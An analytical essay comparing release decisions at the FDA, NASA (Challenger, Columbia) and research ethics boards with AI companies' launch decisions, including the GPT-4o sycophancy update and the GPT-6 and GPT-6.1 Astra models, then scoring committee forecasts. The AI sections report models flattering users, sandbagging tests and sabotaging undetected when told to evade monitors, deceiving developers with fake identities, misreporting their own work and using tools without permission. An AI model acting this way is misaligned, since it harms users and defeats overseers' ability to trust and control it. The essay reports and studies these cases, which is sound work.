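The FDA conventionally expects trials to give a drug that doesn't work at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that this chance should be 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer if the aim is to do patients the least harm overall. By this measure, the standard rule is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

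*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, explains the method, which scores harm from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm from taking a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 per patient. They set the harm from rejecting a drug that works at the severity of the disease it would have treated, which they estimated from deaths and disability among American patients as 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted harm during the trial, because a larger trial exposes more people to a useless drug or makes everyone wait longer for a good one.

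These numbers fit the formula for the release threshold, D/(D + H), where H is the harm from approving a useless drug and D is the harm from rejecting a good one. The threshold is the highest acceptable chance that a drug is useless once the trial results are in. For pancreatic cancer it is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91%, so a regulator using these weights should approve a drug even if it is 90% likely to be useless. For prostate cancer it is about 42%. Both are far above 2.5% because that figure is a different probability, the chance that a useless drug passes its trial.

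Some of Montazerhodjat and Lo's inputs are rough. They used 0.07 for every drug and assumed that a new drug is as likely to work as not. But anyone who disagrees with their result can see which number to dispute, which they can't do with a policy that promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

An AI company could likewise set different thresholds for different products. For example, a model that helps vetted hospital staff fix security holes might justify more risk than a slightly better general chatbot. But the company couldn't reuse the numbers from drug approval, because a patient who takes a bad drug mostly risks their own health and has usually agreed to take it, while a dangerous model can hurt people who have never used it. The damage from one model release also has no obvious upper limit, and AI companies have no equivalent of the national disease statistics used to set the weights.

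### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night in Florida. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, worried that the cold would stiffen the rubber, and they held a teleconference with NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

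Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F, the O-ring temperature on the coldest flight so far. The Marshall managers objected strongly. One asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice, which in effect gave Thiokol a veto at that point.

Gas had leaked past the O-rings on a flight at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains that this seemed to undermine the engineers' evidence linking the leaks to cold. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately and left the line for about half an hour.

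During the break, two engineers repeated their objections until they felt nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund's staff had persuaded him to oppose the launch, but according to the Online Ethics Center, he reversed himself under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management. Four managers made the decision, and nobody polled the engineers.

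Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Its senior representative at Kennedy, Allan McDonald, declined to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed and faxed it. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reported later in 1986. It concluded that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the written advice against it, or that the engineers still opposed it after their managers had changed position. It wrote that the officials would very probably not have launched if they had known everything.

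Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that Thiokol had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". In reviews before a flight, the contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready, and no one announced that this had changed. The managers asked for stronger evidence of danger than the engineers had, then treated the lack of it as grounds to launch.

The discussion before the Challenger launch concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature, although better evidence was available. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident looked at all 24 earlier flights, including those without O-ring damage. Heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being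 among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.3%. A release committee can make the same mistake by reading only the alarming test results and ignoring the conditions under which the model behaved well.

Two features of that night could recur at an AI company. Thiokol's veto was weak because the company wanted to keep NASA as a customer, and a safety officer's veto may be weak because the officer wants to keep their job. The chain of command also turned a divided opinion into a unanimous one before passing it up. OpenAI's SAG could do the same, since its chair decides what it recommends. NASA would have needed only one more fax to send every written objection to the final decision-maker.

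But NASA would have lost unusually little by delaying Challenger's launch, because waiting for a warmer day would have removed the immediate danger. An AI company that delays a model often has to work out what is wrong with it before releasing it, and can't be sure how long that will take.

### Columbia, and an authority that doesn't own the schedule

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers who saw the film wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the damage in orbit. Shuttle managers turned the idea down. Columbia broke apart on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

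In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board directed much of its criticism at the Mission Management Team, the managers who handled problems during the flight. NASA's rules called for the team to meet every day, but it met five times in 16 days. Its chair asked whether there was a formal requirement for the photographs the engineers wanted, but the engineers could hardly show that they needed them without first knowing how bad the damage was. The board noted that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof as in 1986.

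Photographing the wing would have taken few resources, while the shuttle and its crew were at risk. The managers' main argument against photographs was that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. The board later had NASA study this, and found that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but might have worked if managers had learned of the damage early enough. A committee that believes a problem has no solution has less reason to look for the problem, and so may never discover that its belief is wrong.

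The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would set the shuttle's technical requirements, be the only body able to grant exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

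No large AI developer describes a body quite like this. The nearest equivalent would be a group that writes the test requirements, has sole power to waive them, and gets its budget from the board of directors instead of the executive who wants to launch. It might only need to control waivers, not approve every release, because launches that worry people tend to need a waiver.

Formal independence isn't enough. After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters, but 17 years later the board investigating the Columbia accident found that many safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for their funding.

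The comparison with AI is weaker on the technical side. NASA knew what an undamaged wing looked like and could write down how much damage it would tolerate. Nobody can yet specify a safe AI model as precisely, so an independent authority at an AI company would have to rely more on judgment, and any exceptions it granted would be easier to defend.

### Were the managers the problem?

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame for the Challenger accident on managers. It said that managers at NASA and Thiokol at first didn't see the faulty joint as a problem, then didn't fix it, and finally accepted it as a normal risk of flying. It also found that as the problem got worse, NASA played it down in briefings. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

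The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and that the important mistakes happened gradually over several years. The design allowed for no O-ring damage. When some appeared on the shuttle's second flight in 1981, engineers studied it, concluded that there was a safety margin and accepted it. Slightly worse damage on later flights then looked close to normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, engineers who objected the night before Challenger's launch had helped approve earlier flights despite O-ring damage.

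The safe flights should have reassured people less than they did. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the shuttle would still have a 38% chance of completing 24 flights in a row. Similarly, pieces of foam had fallen off on many flights before one destroyed Columbia.

Vaughan's account doesn't clear the managers completely. Someone still chose not to tell senior officials about the engineers' objections, and gradual acceptance doesn't explain that choice very well. It better explains why experienced people on both ends of the call had come to tolerate a seal that leaked. NASA needed better managers if bad ones caused the accident, but if Vaughan is right, decent replacements would probably have come to accept the leaks too.

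AI companies seem especially exposed to this kind of drift. Suppose a company decides that a model may ignore a safety instruction in at most 1% of tests. One model scores 1.2%, and the company makes an exception because the launch is close and the excess is small. Nothing bad happens. The next model scores 1.5%, which is 50% over the limit but now looks like a small change from the last model. A committee that compares each model only with its predecessor could go on like this for years without making a reckless decision at any single meeting.

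Sometimes a limit was too strict, and experience is a good reason to relax it. A company could distinguish these cases from unjustified loosening by changing limits only between launches, with written reasons, and by comparing every model with the original limit as well as the previous model. Adding up past exceptions would also help, because five small ones in a row deserve more attention than any one of them did alone.

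### Do different boards reach the same verdict?

A hospital or university that wants to study people usually needs permission from a research ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board. A study at many sites used to need approval from a board at each one, so researchers could compare how dozens of committees judged the same proposal.

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes how review boards handled a low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Two boards picked at random would have treated it the same way only 56% of the time. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

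Strictness didn't always protect anyone, either. Twelve boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

Boards also handle riskier research inconsistently. Silverman, Hull and Sugarman (2001) compared how 16 boards handled a trial for patients with severe lung injury. One waived the requirement for informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone and three allowed prisoners to take part. To test boards at American universities, Goldman and Katz (1982) sent them three flawed proposals. The 22 boards that took part applied ethical, scientific and consent standards inconsistently.

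Some variation between boards is legitimate, because a board may know something about its own patients. But the veterans' clinics belonged to one health system and followed the same federal rules, so local conditions are unlikely to explain both an exemption and a rejection.

An AI company's release committee is normally the only group that sees the full evidence about a model, so nobody knows whether other equally qualified people would have agreed with its decision. The company could find out by giving an old set of test reports, with the outcome removed, to two or three separate panels. If the panels disagreed, the actual decision depended partly on who was on the committee. Even panels that agreed could all be wrong, particularly if the danger didn't show up in the reports.

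American regulators responded to the ethics boards' disagreements mainly by reducing the number of boards that review each study. Since 2018 the National Institutes of Health has generally required the multi-site studies it funds to use a single board. This saves a lot of time and guarantees that every site gets the same decision, but it doesn't make the decision more accurate. It also removes the chance to compare how different boards judge the same study, which is how the disagreements were found.

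Disagreement among ethics boards is less dangerous than disagreement among release committees because a board that wrongly approved a study allowed only its own site to enrol patients. If one AI company wrongly publishes a model's weights, anyone in the world can get them.

### Why the disasters can mislead

Investigators have reconstructed the Challenger and Columbia decisions almost hour by hour, but hardly anyone does this for a launch that went well. After an accident, investigators look for a warning that somebody ignored, and in a large organisation they will often find one. How much that warning should have worried people depends on how often similar warnings came before safe launches.

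Suppose two of 100 launches end in disaster, and engineers objected before both. If they objected to none of the other 98, managers clearly should have listened. If they also objected to 20 of the safe launches, stopping for every objection would have meant 20 needless holds to prevent two disasters. That would still be worthwhile if a disaster were more than ten times as bad as a needless hold, but this tradeoff is easy to miss in hindsight.

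In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had done more work on the fuel tank's foam insulation. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing partly that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. If it had been lost, the two officials' advice would now be as well known as the memos that warned about Challenger's O-rings. The safe return doesn't prove Griffin was right, since a launch with a 10% chance of disaster ends well nine times out of ten.

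A better reason to learn from this case rather than from the two accidents is that the objections reached the person who decided, he explained publicly why he disagreed, and everyone knew the decision was his. NASA could still have been wrong to launch, but not because the objections never reached the person deciding, as happened in 1986.

The older approval bodies also get far more feedback than a release committee. A fund can later see the price of every stock it bought or rejected. Doctors and drug companies report side effects to the FDA for years after an approval, and the agency can demand further studies. A leading AI company makes perhaps a handful of major release decisions a year, and it may be unable to tell whether a later cyberattack depended on its model, a rival's or neither.

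Outsiders also have less power to check an AI company's decisions. Drug companies can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, and two independent boards questioned NASA's staff and published their findings. California's law, by contrast, leaves the release decision to the AI developer. If a launch goes wrong, the first people to investigate will usually be colleagues of those who approved it.

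## What happened at actual AI release decisions?

The public knows the details of only a few release decisions at AI companies, and seldom knows who made them. In the best-documented launch that went wrong, OpenAI trusted good test scores over its own testers' unease. In 2026, when the test results were alarming, it restricted one model and cancelled another. These cases show a fair amount about the evidence the companies had but much less about committees, because the companies haven't published any votes or dissents.

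### Two launches that went ahead

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major new uses of OpenAI's models before launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He said the board later learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider launch. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that it had included some results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had approved it only afterwards.

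OpenAI's own directors seem to have found out by accident. In *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Keach Hagey reports that an employee told one of them about it in a hallway after a board meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three contentious GPT-4 features. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one. Toner has since said publicly that Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the directors had fired Altman over a breakdown in trust, not over product safety.

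It isn't publicly known who at Microsoft authorised the test, or what the safety board would have decided if Microsoft had asked first, so the case can't show whether the board was too strict or too lenient. A committee can't use its veto if the people running a launch don't submit the launch for review. The later approval isn't very reassuring, because by then a refusal would have meant withdrawing something already in use.

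OpenAI has given a much fuller account of its own mistake with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

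None of the testers explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no pre-launch test for it. It had to choose between the good scores and what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it went with the scores and launched the model. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

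OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call", a rare case of a company admitting a mistaken release. It wrote only that "we" decided, so outsiders don't know who overruled the testers or whether the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) saw the update.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting test results override the testers' judgment. I think he is right, because the A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it used the same kind of rating to judge A/B tests. The test therefore measured whether people liked the model's answers, which is what training had probably pushed the model towards.

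Suppose one update in ten has a hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 31%. If users enjoy a flattering model as much as a sound one, their approval shouldn't lower that figure. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, so nobody outside the company can replace these invented numbers with real ones.

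OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and the results hadn't directly blocked launches. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback. But it didn't say how many testers must object, or who judges whether their objection is serious enough, so testers' objections may get more attention but still not be enough to stop a launch.

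### Releasing with extra protection

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone.

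The extra safeguards included filters for a narrow range of weapons-related requests and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic's policy at the time gave the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the company didn't say what either of them argued. Nobody knows whether the model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards. If it wasn't, they mainly hurt users whose harmless questions about biology or chemistry set off a filter, which is a much smaller loss than a cancelled launch.

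In August 2026, OpenAI similarly said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. It attributed that conclusion to test results from the previous few days and expert assessments (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration it planned to delay the release (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

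OpenAI then tested whether Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

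On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and said that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. If refusals were the only barrier and each try were independent, an attacker with ten tries would still succeed at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore added software that looks for misuse, and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

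OpenAI released the rest of the model to everybody else on 3 September. That day, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When staff instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI went ahead because these failures mostly appeared when testers asked for them, and because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

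On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. For example, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. In OpenAI's own earlier test, by contrast, Sol went after bait targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. That test may have missed occasional attacks, because a model that did so in 5% of runs would still have about an 8% chance of a clean record over 50 runs, and OpenAI's announcement didn't give the number of runs.

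The two results show how much a release committee's view of a model can depend on who tested it. They don't strictly contradict each other, since the scenarios differed and Astra often seemed aware that the institute's scenarios were simulated. They also don't show that releasing Astra was a mistake.

OpenAI didn't mention any advice from the SAG in its August and September announcements, or say whether the chief executive or a delegate accepted the remaining risk. The launch came 27 days after the first warning, but the length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI had never announced the date it originally planned.

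### Delaying, cancelling and shelving

OpenAI had postponed a release once before to do more safety tests, in July 2025, when it delayed a model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. In a statement quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, Altman said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The company released the model the following month as gpt-oss.

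The gpt-oss case is unusual because OpenAI published a conclusion by the SAG. According to the document that accompanied the model, staff had retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it. The SAG reviewed the results and concluded that even this version fell short of the High danger level for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This finding is about the model's capabilities and doesn't show whether the SAG recommended the launch or whether any of its members disagreed.

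On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Zeff (2026) first reported the decision in a Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, which said that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

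Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*). Where OpenAI sets that bar is partly a matter of taste, since a model that asks permission for everything is safe but not very useful. Jain told journalists that the company had to balance staying within the scope of a task against "avoiding laziness" when the model runs into difficulties (quoted in Kobie (2026), *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

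Jain explained the decision, but the news reports don't establish that she made it, or that she could have blocked the launch if Altman had wanted it. They also don't mention the SAG or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano joined that committee in the same month, but I know of no evidence that he or the committee had anything to do with the cancellation.

NPR called the decision a delay, while the Journal said that OpenAI was scrapping the model. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI dropped this version but, according to Jackson, planned to keep using its base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety failings.

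In March 2026, OpenAI also shelved an "adult mode", a new use of its existing models that would have let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman had announced it the previous October. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) gives a detailed account, but it deserves some caution because the site, now closed, used AI to write its articles.

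According to The Daily Perspective, every member of OpenAI's council of outside advisers on well-being opposed the launch, fearing that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get access. The company's age-prediction system was misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. Staff were also struggling to keep ChatGPT from generating illegal material.

OpenAI might have dropped adult mode even if its advisers had supported it. Investors reportedly saw the feature as a risky distraction from selling to businesses and programmers, and the company was cutting back on consumer products anyway. It closed its video generator, Sora, within days.

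### What the objectors had, and what they could do

The table compares the seven cases.

| Decision | Reason for doubt | Could the doubters block it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | No review beforehand | In principle, but Microsoft didn't ask first | Test went ahead, approval came later |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' impressions | Apparently not | Full launch, withdrawn within days |
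| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Danger that tests couldn't rule out | Not known | Full launch with stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Unfinished safety tests | Not known | Released the next month |
| ChatGPT adult mode, March 2026 | Advisers' judgment and a 12% error rate | Not the advisers | Shelved |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Test scores and expert assessments | Not known | Delayed, then released with limits on cyber use |
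| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse results in two areas | Not known | Cancelled |

The GPT-4o update is the only case in which test results were good and the only evidence against release was human judgment. OpenAI released it. Every time OpenAI held something back in 2026, the people with doubts had test results to support them. Companies may find it easier to act on a score than on a feeling, or serious dangers may usually show up in the scores as well. With only one case where the doubts lacked support from test results, we can't tell which explanation is right.

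Measuring deception also didn't remove the need for judgment. OpenAI hasn't published a limit for deception that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded, so somebody had to decide that it was too much worse than its predecessor. Comparing a model with the previous one is a sensible way to catch a sudden decline, but it makes the standard depend on how good the previous model was. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model yet, and GPT-6.1 might have been acceptable if it had followed a worse model.

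Limited release was a possible compromise in some of these cases but not others. With GPT-6 Astra, much of the danger came from a few advanced uses by people with bad intentions, so OpenAI could restrict those uses and sell the model for others. Anthropic similarly first offered its own powerful cyber model, Claude Mythos, only to approved organisations, then released a safer version in June 2026.

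GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were harder to contain by limiting access. A model that hides what it has done or uses services without permission can cause trouble even for an honest customer. Releasing it only to trusted organisations would have reduced the number of incidents but left the behaviour unchanged. This may be why OpenAI cancelled the launch instead of narrowing it, although Jain did not discuss a narrower launch in published remarks.

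Adult mode was already a limited release because it was supposed to exclude children, but the 12% error rate undermined that limit. The GPT-4o A/B test was also limited, exposing few people to the faulty update, but it gave OpenAI false confidence because it measured the wrong thing. A trial run is hardly possible with downloadable weights, since one recipient can pass the files on to everyone else.

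### Why did OpenAI hold back in 2026?

OpenAI stressed test results as the reason for the two Astra decisions. Security incidents, political pressure and the small downside of waiting could also explain them.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, citing the July break-in at Hugging Face and the early Astra results. Yet it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. The timing suggests that the break-in mattered a lot for the pause, because OpenAI says it began shutting down risky research immediately afterwards. The restrictions on Astra's release followed more directly from its cyber scores, since OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level.

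An incident alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a company pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic found its models, too, had breached real systems during testing. But Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI in pausing. Its reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), was that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. The companies' incidents may also have differed in seriousness.

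Politicians were also pressing the companies. In July, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their models. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. That threat can explain the timing of the announcement better than it explains the pause, because if the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, before Sanders spoke.

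OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra at another tense moment. It had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. In response to some people's suspicion that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, Jackson points out that it was announced a day before OpenAI's developer conference, that users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

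OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days later. It was under heavy pressure on both dates, so pressure alone didn't stop every launch. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 behaved better than the model before it, and GPT-6.1 behaved worse. This gives a little support to the view that test results made the difference.

But more incidents had also become public in those 25 days, and the harm from holding the model back (D in the formula for the release threshold) had become small. By late September, customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI expected its next models to be even more capable. A company could reasonably cancel a minor upgrade at a level of risk it would accept for a major one, so the GPT-6.1 decision is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if a model with the same faults were its only way to compete with a rival.

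The explanations also overlap, because incidents can lead to better tests. OpenAI modelled its bait-target test on the Hugging Face break-in and introduced a new set of alignment tests with GPT-6 Astra. A model as badly behaved as GPT-6.1 might have passed a year earlier, when nobody was measuring such behaviour as closely. I think the test results are the best-supported immediate reason for the cancellation, and the summer's incidents are a large part of why the company was looking for such results and took them seriously. Nothing published so far is enough to estimate how much the design of OpenAI's committees contributed.

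### Who chose these cases?

Somebody decided to make each of these cases public. OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of them, and a former employee revealed the Indian test. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of GPT-6.1, but it interviewed Jain, so the company was cooperating. Companies have good reason to publicise holds that make them look careful. They usually explain a bad launch only when too many people have noticed for them to stay silent.

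This can badly distort what outsiders see. Suppose a company's testers object to 10 planned releases. The company launches six and holds back four. Two of the six launches go visibly wrong, and the company announces three of the four holds. The public then knows of five disputed decisions, three holds and two failures. The company seems to listen to its testers 60% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Ignoring them also seems to always end badly, when it did so in only a third of cases.

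OpenAI dropped at least one other model with hardly any explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack and has since been deactivated. The company hasn't publicly named it. Outsiders might never have heard of the model if it hadn't helped break into another company. They can't know how many other models OpenAI or its rivals have quietly dropped, or whether safety was the reason.

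Five of the seven cases concern OpenAI's own launches, and a sixth involves a test of its technology. OpenAI has more users than most AI companies, attracts more reporters and has published unusually long explanations of some decisions, so its disputes are more likely to become public. Other companies may have had disputed launches that were never disclosed. The number of cases therefore doesn't show that OpenAI makes more mistakes or is more cautious than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

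Companies occasionally release a model they had held back, which gives outsiders some evidence about whether holding it back was necessary. In 2019 OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, then released progressively larger versions over the following months. When it published the largest that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The initial fear may have been exaggerated, or the slow release may have given people time to prepare. If OpenAI never releases GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders will have even less evidence, because nobody will see what it would have done with millions of users.

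## How could anyone tell whether a release committee is well calibrated?

Nobody can tell from a company's launches alone whether its release committee is well calibrated, meaning that the events it predicts happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. Launches are few, serious harm is rare, and models the committee held back leave no results to check. A company could learn more by scoring the committee's predictions about smaller events, such as whether testers will get past a model's safeguards within a month. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside reviewers much more access in late 2026, but those reviewers mostly examine the evidence behind a decision rather than the decision itself.

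### Scoring a forecast

No one can score a committee's calibration unless the committee states its forecasts as numbers. In 1951 a board of American intelligence officials agreed to warn of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, the answers ran from 20% to 80%.

AI companies often rate risks in words too. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" that month. Nobody can score a rating like that unless the company says which probabilities it covers. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove.

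The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a company releases ten models and one causes serious harm. A committee that gave each model a 10% risk has a squared error of 0.01 on each of the nine harmless models and 0.81 on the harmful one, for an average of 0.090. A committee that gave each a 1% risk has a squared error of almost zero on each of the nine and 0.98 on the harmful one, for an average of 0.098.

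Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the risk is 10% can expect a score of 0.090 by reporting 10%, 0.098 by reporting 1%, and 0.130 by reporting 30%.

But ten launches are only weak evidence of which committee is better calibrated. One failure in ten is about four times as likely if the true risk is 10% as if it is 1%, so someone who had trusted both committees equally should now be about 81% confident in the one that said 10%. Even if every model carries a 10% risk, there was a 35% chance that none of the ten would cause harm, and the committee that said 1% would then have scored better.

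The Brier score also barely distinguishes one small probability from another. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. As the table shows, it penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does.

| Risk stated for each of ten models | Brier score, one failure | Brier score, no failures | Logarithmic score, one failure | Logarithmic score, no failures |
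|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.0001 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.0998 | 0.000001 | 0.69 | 0.001 |

The logarithmic score suits a committee with a release threshold of 1% or less, though a single failure can dominate the overall score. A member who said 0% would get an infinitely bad score the first time something went wrong.

Neither score can detect a wrong release threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the faultless committee and the one with the wrong threshold stated identical probabilities, so both have a Brier score of 0.0135. The poorly calibrated committee scores only slightly worse, at 0.0139. To check the threshold, someone has to compare the risks the committee stated with which models the company then released.

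### What a clean record proves

Most companies' records will probably contain no catastrophe, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If 60 independent releases cause no severe harm, the rate of severe harm could still be almost 5% per release at the usual 95% confidence level, because a run of 60 clean releases would happen 5% of the time at that rate. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean releases, or about 60 years for a company with five major releases a year. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

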